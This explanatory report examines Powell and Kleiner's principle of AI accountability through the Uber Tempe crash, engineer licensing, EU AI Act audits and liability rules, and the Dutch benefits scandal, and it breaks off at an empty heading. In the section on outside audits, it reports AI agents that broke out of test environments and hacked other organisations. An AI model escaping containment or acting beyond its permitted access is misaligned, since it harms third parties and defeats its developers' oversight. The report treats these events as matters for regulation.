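# Juliette Powell's principle of holding AI stakeholders accountable

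## What is the principle, and where did it come from?

"Hold stakeholders accountable" is the fifth of seven principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) that Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner proposed in their book *The AI Dilemma*. The principle is that the people and organisations with power over an automated system should answer for the harm it does. Berrett-Koehler published the book in August 2023 for business leaders, technologists, regulators and concerned citizens. The first chapter explains who holds power over AI, and each principle then has its own chapter, so accountability is covered in the sixth. This report's account of that chapter is based on the publisher's descriptions, the book's openly available first chapter, Powell and Kleiner's interviews and talk slides, and press reports.

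Powell won Miss Canada in 1989, presented music television in Montreal and Toronto, worked as a business reporter and later advised companies and governments on technology. Kleiner is a writer and editor who works on management and strategy. The two met in 2014, according to iNFOnews' obituary *Juliette Powell, ravishing MuchMusic host turned insightful tech critic, dies at 54*, published after her death in June 2025. Both taught at New York University. On her website, Powell described herself as founder and managing partner of their consultancy, Kleiner Powell International, which advises organisations on AI from New York City. The obituary dates the firm to 2024, but it must be older, because Powell and Kleiner credited a figure in their 2023 book to it. Its clients are the kind of organisation the principle would hold to account, which helps explain why so much of their advice consists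 of things a business can do.

### Triple-A systems, accountability and liability

Powell and Kleiner use the word "AI" because the public does, but they also use their own term, "Triple-A systems". In two slide decks for talks in autumn 2023, Powell's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and Kleiner's *Beyond Accounting* (2023), the three As stand for autonomous, adaptive and algorithmic. An autonomous system performs tasks in complex surroundings without constant human guidance. An adaptive system improves by learning from experience, and software code manages what an algorithmic system does. On her website, however, Powell wrote of "autonomous and automated algorithmic systems", with "automated" in place of "adaptive".

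The choice of word affects who is held accountable. A program that refuses welfare payments by a fixed rule automates a decision but doesn't learn, so a strict reading of "adaptive" would exclude it, though that would not help a family it turned down. The term makes most sense if it covers algorithmic, autonomous and automated systems, whether or not they learn.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences for it. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, is one form of it. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients for scans, and it puts a woman with a tumour near the bottom of the list. If a court orders the hospital to pay her damages, the hospital is liable. If a health inspectorate can make the managers explain why nobody checked the rankings, and can switch the software off when the explanation is poor,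 the managers are accountable even if no one owes her money.

### From company ethics codes to seven principles

The book grew out of Powell's thesis for a sociology degree at Columbia University, "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", according to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain. Self-regulation here means that companies voluntarily set and enforce their own rules, and Powell came to think that the large technology companies could not do it. It was an undergraduate thesis, according to TechTarget, a technology publisher that interviewed both authors on its podcast. The book also draws on Powell's consulting work at Intel.

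In a 2024 interview, CXOTalk's *Building Ethical AI*, Powell said she went back to university in 2017, after years in industry, because people who build AI systems rarely have time to think about what the systems do to society. She tested her hypothesis on engineers she knew in companies, governments and non-profit organisations. It seemed to her that every other company was writing its own principles of responsible technology at the time, and much of this looked like greenwashing, because the companies professed an ideal but had no real way of putting it into practice. She then analysed what the codes had in common, and she said the seven principles are essentially the result.

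Company codes are an odd source for a principle of accountability. The overlap between them is good evidence of what companies were willing to promise, but rather poor evidence of what protects people, particularly if Powell was right that many of the promises were empty. If the codes already agreed on accountability, then naming it added little, and whatever the book contributes has to be a way of making companies keep that promise.

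In the autumn of 2022, the White House published a blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with five principles. Powell and Kleiner write that all five matched principles they had already identified, and that they opened five of their chapters with them. This account appears in the book's first chapter, *Four Logics of Power*, which is openly available from Berrett-Koehler.

The seven principles, in the order SupplyChainBrain gives, are to be intentional about risk to humans, open the closed box, reclaim data rights for people, confront and question bias, hold stakeholders accountable, favor loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction. The publisher's final description of Powell and Kleiner's *The AI Dilemma* divides them into four about AI systems and three about the organisations that create them. Accountability is the first of the three about organisations. In an early blurb, preserved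 in a library catalogue, accountability came sixth and loose coupling fourth, ahead of bias, so a principle about organisations sat among those about systems.

The division matters in practice because engineers can test a system for bias or make its workings easier to explain, but only an arrangement among people can make someone answer for it. Powell and Kleiner describe the same division in slightly different terms on Kleiner's web page for the book, placing accountability, diversity of thought and creative friction on the organisational side.

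Accountability nonetheless relies partly on Powell's other principles. Loose coupling means structuring an organisation so that staff can isolate a problem in one area before it spreads. Creative friction includes psychological safety, so that anyone involved in developing software can report a problem without fear of reprisal. An organisation whose staff are afraid to report problems will have little to tell an outsider who asks what went wrong. Explainability, the subject of the second principle, matters for the same reason. Powell asked CXOTalk's audience to imagine that a facial recognition system had mistaken her for a criminal. If only the company can see inside the system, she said, her lawyer cannot defend her and a judge has no basis for a ruling.

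### Three wordings of the principle

The early blurb explains the principle in one instruction: "Resolve the impediments that keep technology from being regulated effectively." On this wording, the problem lies with the law. The blurb doesn't name the impediments, and a company reading it would learn nothing about its own duties, except perhaps that it should stop obstructing regulators.

By the final description, the emphasis had moved to companies. Organisations that create AI systems need procedures "to hold them accountable for negative consequences". This adds harm as a trigger for the procedures, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. It leaves open whether the procedures should be internal, such as a review board, or external, such as a court. Digital Journal, a news site, leans towards the internal reading, since its account of the book mentions five steps that businesses can take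 to build AI accountability.

In SupplyChainBrain's account, which draws on an interview with Kleiner, governments and corporations should both be accountable for the consequences of what they do with AI. It is also the most specific account of how to achieve this. Powell and Kleiner want strict standards of practice, proper data governance, and monitoring of, in their words, "external harms, as well as internal failures". Monitoring external harms is important because they fall on people outside the company and may never appear in its records unless someone looks for them, whereas a company has every reason to notice an internal failure such as a crashed server or a product that does not sell.

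The three wordings are compatible but not equivalent, and they differ most on the role of governments. In the early blurb, governments hold others accountable. The final description does not mention them, and SupplyChainBrain's version includes them among those to be held accountable.

Powell and Kleiner's own example fits SupplyChainBrain's version better. Their slides illustrate the principle with the Dutch government, which in their view never fully answered for the people its anti-fraud system wrongly flagged. They do not name the case, but it is probably the childcare benefits scandal. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), discriminatory algorithms led Dutch tax authorities to falsely accuse thousands of parents of fraud, and the consequences included debt, broken marriages and the removal of children from their families. The organisation at fault was a public body using a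 system. The final description, which refers to "organizations that create AI systems", would cover such a body only if it had also built the system, and many organisations that do harm with software have bought it from somebody else.

Powell also went further than any of the three wordings. TechTarget reported that on the podcast she called for computer and systems engineers to be accountable for their work, alongside their companies, and for training in responsible work ethics. That would add a professional duty, similar to a doctor's, to a principle the publisher presents as being about organisations.

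The authors' examples make sense only if the "stakeholders" in the principle are those with power over the system. The word normally covers anyone who makes, sells, uses, regulates or is affected by a system. In the open first chapter, stakeholders are the people to whom AI should be responsible, above all those whom society has marginalised, but in the name of the principle they are the people who must answer. Taken literally, the principle would hold the Dutch parents accountable along with the tax authority, which nobody intends. Powell did tell CXOTalk that "we are all responsible for the technologies that we embrace into our lives", but in the same answer she spoke of the billions of people now coming online with no idea that algorithms are there, and it would be strange to demand an explanation from them.

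### The four logics of power

The open first chapter is about power over AI. Powell and Kleiner sort the people who shape the technology by four "logics of power", or sets of priorities: engineering, corporate, government and social justice. In a grid on his slides, Kleiner puts the engineering and corporate logics on the private side and the social justice and government logics on the public side. Engineering and social justice are the logics of individuals, while corporate and government are the logics of institutions. Powell and Kleiner do not define accountability separately for each logic, but their descriptions suggest what answer would satisfy people in each camp.

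Engineers answer to the customer, meaning the company that buys or licenses the technology, and owe no further explanation once they have built what it ordered. The authors' main source for this is Casey Cerretani, an AI systems engineer and executive who has run teams of hundreds of developers at large technology companies. Engineers told the authors that their first priority is the customer and their second is an interesting technical problem. The people who will use the product or feel its effects may come third, depending on the engineer. "The task is to do the thing that the customer is asking for," Cerretani said. Responsibility for the end user, who is not the customer, passes to interface designers, marketing, customer service or the legal department.

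Cerretani told Powell and Kleiner that he can easily imagine nefarious uses of these systems and that the thought challenges him, but that there is "not much of an organizational conversation around that". More conscientious engineers would not be enough to solve this problem, because their companies give them nowhere to take their concerns. Powell and Kleiner open the chapter with Jennifer Doudna, co-inventor of the CRISPR method of editing genes, who publicly called for a global conversation about its uses and for a pause in research until there was acceptable oversight. A principle of accountability also has to work on people who, unlike Doudna, don't come forward voluntarily.

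Corporate leaders answer to shareholders, who judge them by profit and growth. Cerretani observed that cloud computing businesses growing at 70 per cent a year do not go back and do "a lot of housekeeping", a term Powell and Kleiner take to cover any concern for harm to vulnerable people. They also argue that bad news tends not to reach executives, because the staff who prepare their presentations may include only what they think the executives want to hear. So a board can report fully and honestly to its shareholders on the business without knowing about any harm the business causes.

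Officials think in terms of authority and security. They protect the country, serve its citizens and regard regulation as inevitable, so they consider a company accountable if it meets the state's standards. But governments also buy and build Triple-A systems, and the authors expect that government leaders may have to show that they too are fair and accountable to all citizens.

Social justice advocates put people ahead of efficiency, profit and security. They consider an organisation accountable when it answers to the people its systems affect and gives them a voice. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, whom the authors quote, also wants companies to carry the burden of proof. Advocates push back with petitions, walkouts, leaks and whistleblowing. These can hurt a company, but they depend on public attention, which most people who lose a benefit or a job to a faulty system never get.

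The hospital's scanning software could meet three of these standards and fail the fourth. The engineers built what the hospital asked for, the vendor made its profit, and the product met every rule in force, but the patient still has no explanation. In Berrett-Koehler's open chapter, Powell and Kleiner hold that none of the logics is inherently right or wrong and that people should keep all four in mind when they evaluate a system. This is sensible advice in a design meeting, where an engineer may know how a ranking works and a patients' group may know whom it will hurt. It is less helpful after the harm, when the four answers conflict and someone has to choose between them. A demand that organisations answer for "external harms" already favours the patient, even though Powell and Kleiner describe the logics as equal.

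## Who should answer when an automated system harms someone?

Powell and Kleiner's main example is a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Powell and Kleiner say that an individual "went to jail" for an organisational failure. Vasquez did not go to jail, but they are largely right that the failure was organisational.

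### What the car detected and why it did not brake

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates crashes to prevent more of them. It does not assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

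The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then classified her in several ways, but never as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
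| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The company knew about the danger and relied on the operator to deal with it.

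Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, wrongly states that the system failed to detect Herzberg. The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, and people at Uber had chosen what the software would do with that information. The error affects who looks responsible, because a faulty part might have caused the sensors to miss her.

Uber had also designed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason, and because the pause gave the operator time to take over. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began the pause without alerting the operator. After the pause, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision altogether without exceeding 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although police found that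 the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez grabbed the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up disabled this braking whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided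 the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and was able to run both systems together.

### Operator, company and state

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, Vasquez, failed to monitor the road and the software because of her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, published by the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's estimate she did not need to.

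Vasquez therefore bore some of the blame, but Uber had made a lapse like hers likely. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address "automation complacency" as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research consistently finds that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, yet Uber relied on it as the main protection against a fatal error.

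About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in the roughly ten months before the crash, and Uber dismissed nine of them. That should have alerted managers to a general problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance a few months earlier. Uber had no safety division and no manager dedicated to the risks of testing on public roads.

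The board also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash. The state let companies test with an operator on board without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan, and still did when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. The last contributing factor the board listed was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

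### What the prosecutors decided

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter that March, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Polk gave no reasons and sent the case back so Maricopa could consider other charges. The NTSB did not adopt its report until November.

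Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Before joining Uber, Vasquez had spent more than four years in prison for unrelated offences, which may explain Powell and Kleiner's mistake. The defence lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

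Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported, after the governor had suspended its permission to test there. It also had to open its data and procedures to federal investigators. By the definition used here, this was some accountability, since Uber explained its conduct to outsiders and lost something as a result. But the only criminal penalty fell on Vasquez, the lowest-ranking participant, and because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much of the fault was Uber's.

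### Should software engineers answer for their work as bridge engineers do?

Powell and Kleiner also want to hold the people who write the software responsible. Kleiner explained why on the podcast Imaginize World. An engineer is responsible for making sure a bridge doesn't collapse, and the profession trains and certifies people for that responsibility. Software engineers have no such certification, and nothing like doctors' Hippocratic oath. They release code, discover its faults through use and often enjoy the surprises. Kleiner considered this a great way to work "unless the unintended consequences start to affect people". The comparison supports Powell's call, on TechTarget's podcast, to train engineers and hold them accountable.

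The argument also assumes, though neither of them says so, that the harm comes from decisions engineers could have made differently. In Tempe this was partly true. Engineers could have kept the tracking history, provided for jaywalkers and let the car brake to soften a collision it could not avoid. Uber made all three changes afterwards. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. A professional body could plausibly discipline someone who approved the original design for use on city streets.

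It would need a standard to judge them by, however, and in 2019 there were no federal safety standards for automated driving. Each choice was also easier to defend than the combination. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking might be technically reasonable in a system prone to false alarms, and an engineer responsible only for the pause could have justified it to a panel of colleagues. Disabling Volvo's brakes had a technical reason too. The choices were far more dangerous together, in a car whose only other safeguard was one operator whom nobody checked. Uber had nobody whose whole job was to judge the combined risk.

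Managers made the other important decisions. Uber called the move to a single operator an operational decision, and supervisors left the footage unwatched. An employee cannot fairly answer for a choice they neither made nor could stop. Engineers can answer for their own work, and perhaps for keeping quiet about a danger they understood, but only if they can object without losing their jobs. Bridge engineers are a good model where work needs an engineer's approval to go ahead, but a programmer who writes one component to a manager's specification has no comparable power.

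### Sharma's case for a licensed profession

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would give engineers that power. In a 2025 article in the Washington University Law Review, she proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints from colleagues or the public, and an engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose the right to practise.

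Sharma's leading example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Within months, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the virus, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. Under Sharma's scheme, those errors would be malpractice. The example suits licensing better than the Tempe crash does, because the mistakes were technical and competent colleagues could recognise them.

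Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma answers that this is the reason to create a profession, since its institutions would force the field to mature. That is persuasive as a long-term plan, but it doesn't help the first engineers brought before a tribunal, who could lose their livelihoods under rules their colleagues still dispute. A tribunal could begin with plain incompetence, such as testing a diagnostic tool on the data used to train it, and leave contested design choices until there is more agreement.

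Sharma argues that a licence would embolden engineers to refuse instructions that risk malpractice, in response to the worry that employers will overrule them. This is the most valuable part of the proposal, because if the law requires a licence, a company can replace an engineer who refuses only with another who owes the same professional duty. Sharma also acknowledges that professions can use licensing to shut out competitors, and recommends safeguards. Sharma argues that even the harshest critics of licensing accept it where a service demands great expertise, customers can't easily judge the quality and mistakes affect the wider society.

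Sharma considers regulation and lawsuits vital but insufficient, because governments lack expertise and plaintiffs have rarely beaten technology companies in court. Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who either do not know how to build better systems "or are told not to", but the people who tell them not to would not need a licence. Uber could still have sent Vasquez out alone even if all its software engineers had been licensed.

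### Matching accountability to control

Grote, Parker and Crowston take a different approach in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a paper accepted by the Academy of Management Review. They argue that people should answer only for what they control. They define control as understanding what is happening in a situation and being able to influence it predictably. People with control can prevent harm, and holding them accountable gives them a reason to do so.

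Accountability and control can be mismatched in two ways. Someone may have to answer for an outcome they don't control, or may control an outcome without having to answer for it. Both can happen at once when the party in control passes accountability to someone without control. Powell and Kleiner make a similar but less precise complaint about Tempe. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, so it was fair to make her answer for watching her phone. But she had no control over the disabled Volvo brakes, the one-second pause or the size of the crew, and she got no warning that the car was holding off its brakes. Uber controlled all of these, and Arizona controlled the conditions under which Uber could use the road.

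Grote and colleagues also cite research finding that holding people accountable reduces biases in their decisions only if they understand those biases. If the same is true of complacency, punishing one operator will do little to keep the next from becoming complacent unless the company also explains the problem and designs the job to account for it.

The rule is hard to apply when nobody seems to have full control. Systems that learn from data can behave in ways that even their developers cannot predict, and several companies may supply parts of one system. Grote and colleagues propose that developers and users share information and negotiate the division throughout the system's life. The paper does not test this theory, and a large vendor may well impose its terms on a small customer. The rule could also reward deliberate ignorance, because a company that never looks at its footage can claim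 that it did not understand what was happening. It works better if control includes what a party could have learned with reasonable effort. Uber had the cameras, so it should answer for what it could have learned from their footage.

### Shared accounts of failure

*Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, April 2026) is more sceptical of looking for a culprit. It proposes "narrative responsibility", in which everyone involved reconstructs how a failure came about, including the warnings that people ignored or never voiced. Organisations would do this routinely, without waiting for an accident. The article cites airlines, where panels from several disciplines study automation failures to learn from them. Its cautionary example is Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The quality problems persisted,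 and in 2024 a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight.

The article agrees with Powell and Kleiner that the official response to the Tempe crash concentrated on individual fault and gave too little attention to design, safety culture and regulation. But much of the collective examination it recommends did take place. Uber commissioned internal and external reviews, went back to using two operators in each test vehicle, created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It made these changes while under federal investigation and after losing its permission to test in Arizona, so they are weak evidence that companies will examine themselves this thoroughly without outside pressure.

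The article acknowledges that leaders who control the story can use it to hide their own role, and that the story cannot replace legal duties. Its approach also conflicts with Powell's demand that engineers answer personally, because people who fear for their careers are less likely to admit mistakes. The NTSB's practice suggests a way to reduce this conflict. The board establishes causes without assigning blame and leaves punishment and compensation to the courts. An AI company could likewise keep its reviews of failures separate from disciplinary hearings, provided that an outside body could still obtain the underlying records.

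### How far Powell and Kleiner divide responsibility

Powell and Kleiner's remarks imply that nearly everyone involved in the Tempe case should answer for something. Uber comes first, since they call the crash an organisational failure and want procedures that make organisations answer for harm. Engineers should answer for their work, though Powell did not specify to whom or by what standard. The operator should not take the punishment for the organisation, but this does not mean she had no responsibility, which would be hard to maintain given the evidence about her phone. The principle also covers governments, so Arizona should have had to explain why it required so little of Uber.

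Executives are the least clear case. Powell and Kleiner observe that bad news often fails to reach the top of a company. An executive's ignorance could therefore be an excuse, or it could be a failure to ask. The control rule supports the harsher reading, since senior managers can decide what their staff report to them. Powell and Kleiner do not choose between these readings.

Powell and Kleiner also give no rule for dividing responsibility when several parties are at fault. Ethics Unwrapped quotes a list from the book *Moral AI and How We Get There* of those who might be responsible for Herzberg's death, from Herzberg herself to Uber's safety managers and Arizona's officials, and asks whether all of them are responsible or none. "All of them" fits Powell and Kleiner's principle best, but a court or an employer still has to decide how much responsibility each one bears. If Uber had kept two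 operators in the car and checked their footage every week, and Vasquez had still hidden her phone, more of the responsibility would be hers, but Powell and Kleiner offer no way to work out how much.

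## What do the authors want from law and government?

According to TechTarget, Powell and Kleiner support AI regulation to the extent that it fosters responsible use. Powell told CXOTalk in 2024 that large technology companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves. She pointed out that they ask Congress for rules and then offer to teach it how to write them. But when the host asked whether she believed in regulation, Powell replied that she believed it was coming, "whether you want it or not". She called herself a realist and told companies to prepare.

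In much of that interview, Powell treats the law as a business risk. She warned that fines under the European Union's AI Act, then close to adoption, could reach 6 or 7 per cent of a company's annual revenue, and that class actions on top of the fines could put a company out of business. The final act allows fines of up to 7 per cent, but only for banned practices. Most other breaches carry a maximum of 3 per cent.

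In the book's first chapter, published by Berrett-Koehler, Powell and Kleiner place the burden of resolving the dilemma in its title on governments, but their expectations are modest. They write that no international agreement has completely halted a technology, but many have reduced the dangers. They also warn that automated systems tend to bypass regulation, and that politicians can use the same systems against their rivals.

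More specifically, the authors want outside audits, a burden of proof that falls on companies, and explanations that let wrongly accused people defend themselves. EU law provides for much of the first two, but many of its provisions had not taken effect by early December 2026.

### Outside audits

On the podcast Imaginize World, Kleiner said the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be audited "in the same way that a publicly-held company is financially audited". He expects this kind of auditing to become a major profession. The comparison overstates the requirement, because developers of most high-risk systems may assess their own systems.

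Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone must confirm that it meets the act's requirements, a check the act calls a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains when a "notified body", an outside organisation approved for the task, must do the check. The start dates for the high-risk rules come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the act in July 2026 to postpone them.

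| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems used in hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration, justice or critical infrastructure | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

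A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants will certify its own product. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to such systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. Self-driving cars, one of Kleiner's examples of a high-risk system, are largely exempt from these requirements because vehicles have their own EU safety laws.

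Even outside assessments can be less frequent than financial audits. Auditors examine a listed company's accounts every year, whereas an outside body's certificate can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, before it needs a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner, but changes that occur as a system learns in use do not count as substantial modifications if the developer planned and documented them at the first assessment. This leaves a considerable gap for the systems Powell and Kleiner call adaptive, which could do more harm as they learn without triggering an early reassessment.

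The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate their developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of annual sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to the article, which relays a Bloomberg report. So far the Commission has only requested information and begun to assess the replies.

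The act may not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that it exempts research and that lawyers disagree about how far it applies in this case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption protects the companies, they will face no penalty under this law for the serious failures they disclosed.

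The July amendments also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the office can, with some exceptions, enter the company's EU premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain the system. It can appoint independent auditors to help. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and the office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the company. This comes closer to what Kleiner described, because outsiders can examine the records. However, the office chooses when to look, so a company that attracts no suspicion might never be inspected.

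### The burden of proof

Cathy O'Neil's demand that companies carry the burden of proof could mean that a company must show a system is safe before selling it, or that it must disprove a victim's claim afterwards. The assessments in the EU's AI Act are a weak form of the first requirement. The EU planned two liability laws to address the second but adopted only one.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people who sued over someone's fault, such as a bank's careless use of a lending algorithm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect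 of agreement.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes defect and causation, the two harder points, easier to prove.

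The hospital patient whose tumour went untreated because scanning software ranked her near the bottom of the list might sue the developer. She would first have to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps her referral letter and an expert's opinion that her symptoms were urgent. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for similar patients. If the developer refused, the court would have to presume that the software was defective.

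Suppose instead that the developer hands over thousands of pages and no expert can say exactly why the software ranked her so low. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court will then presume the defect or the link, and the developer has to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the cancer was already untreatable when she was referred.

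This shifts only part of the burden. The patient still has to start the case and find a lawyer and an expert, and she may never learn that software ranked her. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a hiring algorithm rejects a man because of his ethnicity, he has suffered none of these. He could have used the withdrawn directive's rules in a discrimination claim, but now he must rely on other laws and their rules of proof.

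### Explanations and the Dutch benefits scandal

In Powell's example of a mistaken facial recognition match, a company kept the workings of its system secret. Kleiner's slide for this principle appears to describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state, rather than a company, was secretive.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they were not told why the model had flagged a family. They could hardly have explained the decision to the parents. The authority could demand repayment of a whole year's benefits over a small paperwork mistake, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some parents who asked for their files received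 pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

By common estimates at the time, the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents, and the number of recognised victims later grew. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned in December 2019, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and a further €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case because the state was immune from prosecution and they found no grounds to pursue individual officials.

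Kleiner writes on his slide that the government was "not fully held accountable", which is a fair description. Ministers lost office, and the state promised each affected family at least €30,000. But Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. The fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another, so taxpayers, including the parents, paid them.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives a general reason why such penalties have little effect. Governments often have immunity from lawsuits, and even where they waive it, officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. The Dutch case supports this. Its heaviest consequence was the fall of a cabinet, which took years of work by journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyers, and a wrongly accused person cannot rely on that happening.

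Under the AI Act, people will have a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must come from the deployer, which in the Dutch case would be the tax authority. This is very close to what Powell asked for. Public bodies will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and equality bodies can obtain documents about it through the regulators.

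Yet the right depends on the high-risk classification, which does not apply until December 2027. If the tax authority had built such a model itself, it would also carry out its own conformity assessment, because systems that decide on public benefits need no outside assessor. The law's longest delay is for public authorities like the one Powell and Kleiner use to illustrate their principle. Those that already use such systems generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design after the rules begin.

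### Can a defendant blame the AI?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so most people harmed by AI there have to sue under older laws. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

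Powell's principle is meant to stop arguments like one made by Air Canada, which Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not a chatbot had written it.

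California's law leaves the burden of proof with the plaintiff. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. In a case like the Tempe crash, a company could not blame its software but could still argue that the operator was at fault for using a phone. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, concludes that when several companies contribute to an AI agent, they still have good reason to document who is responsible for what.

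### Strict liability or protection in return for oversight

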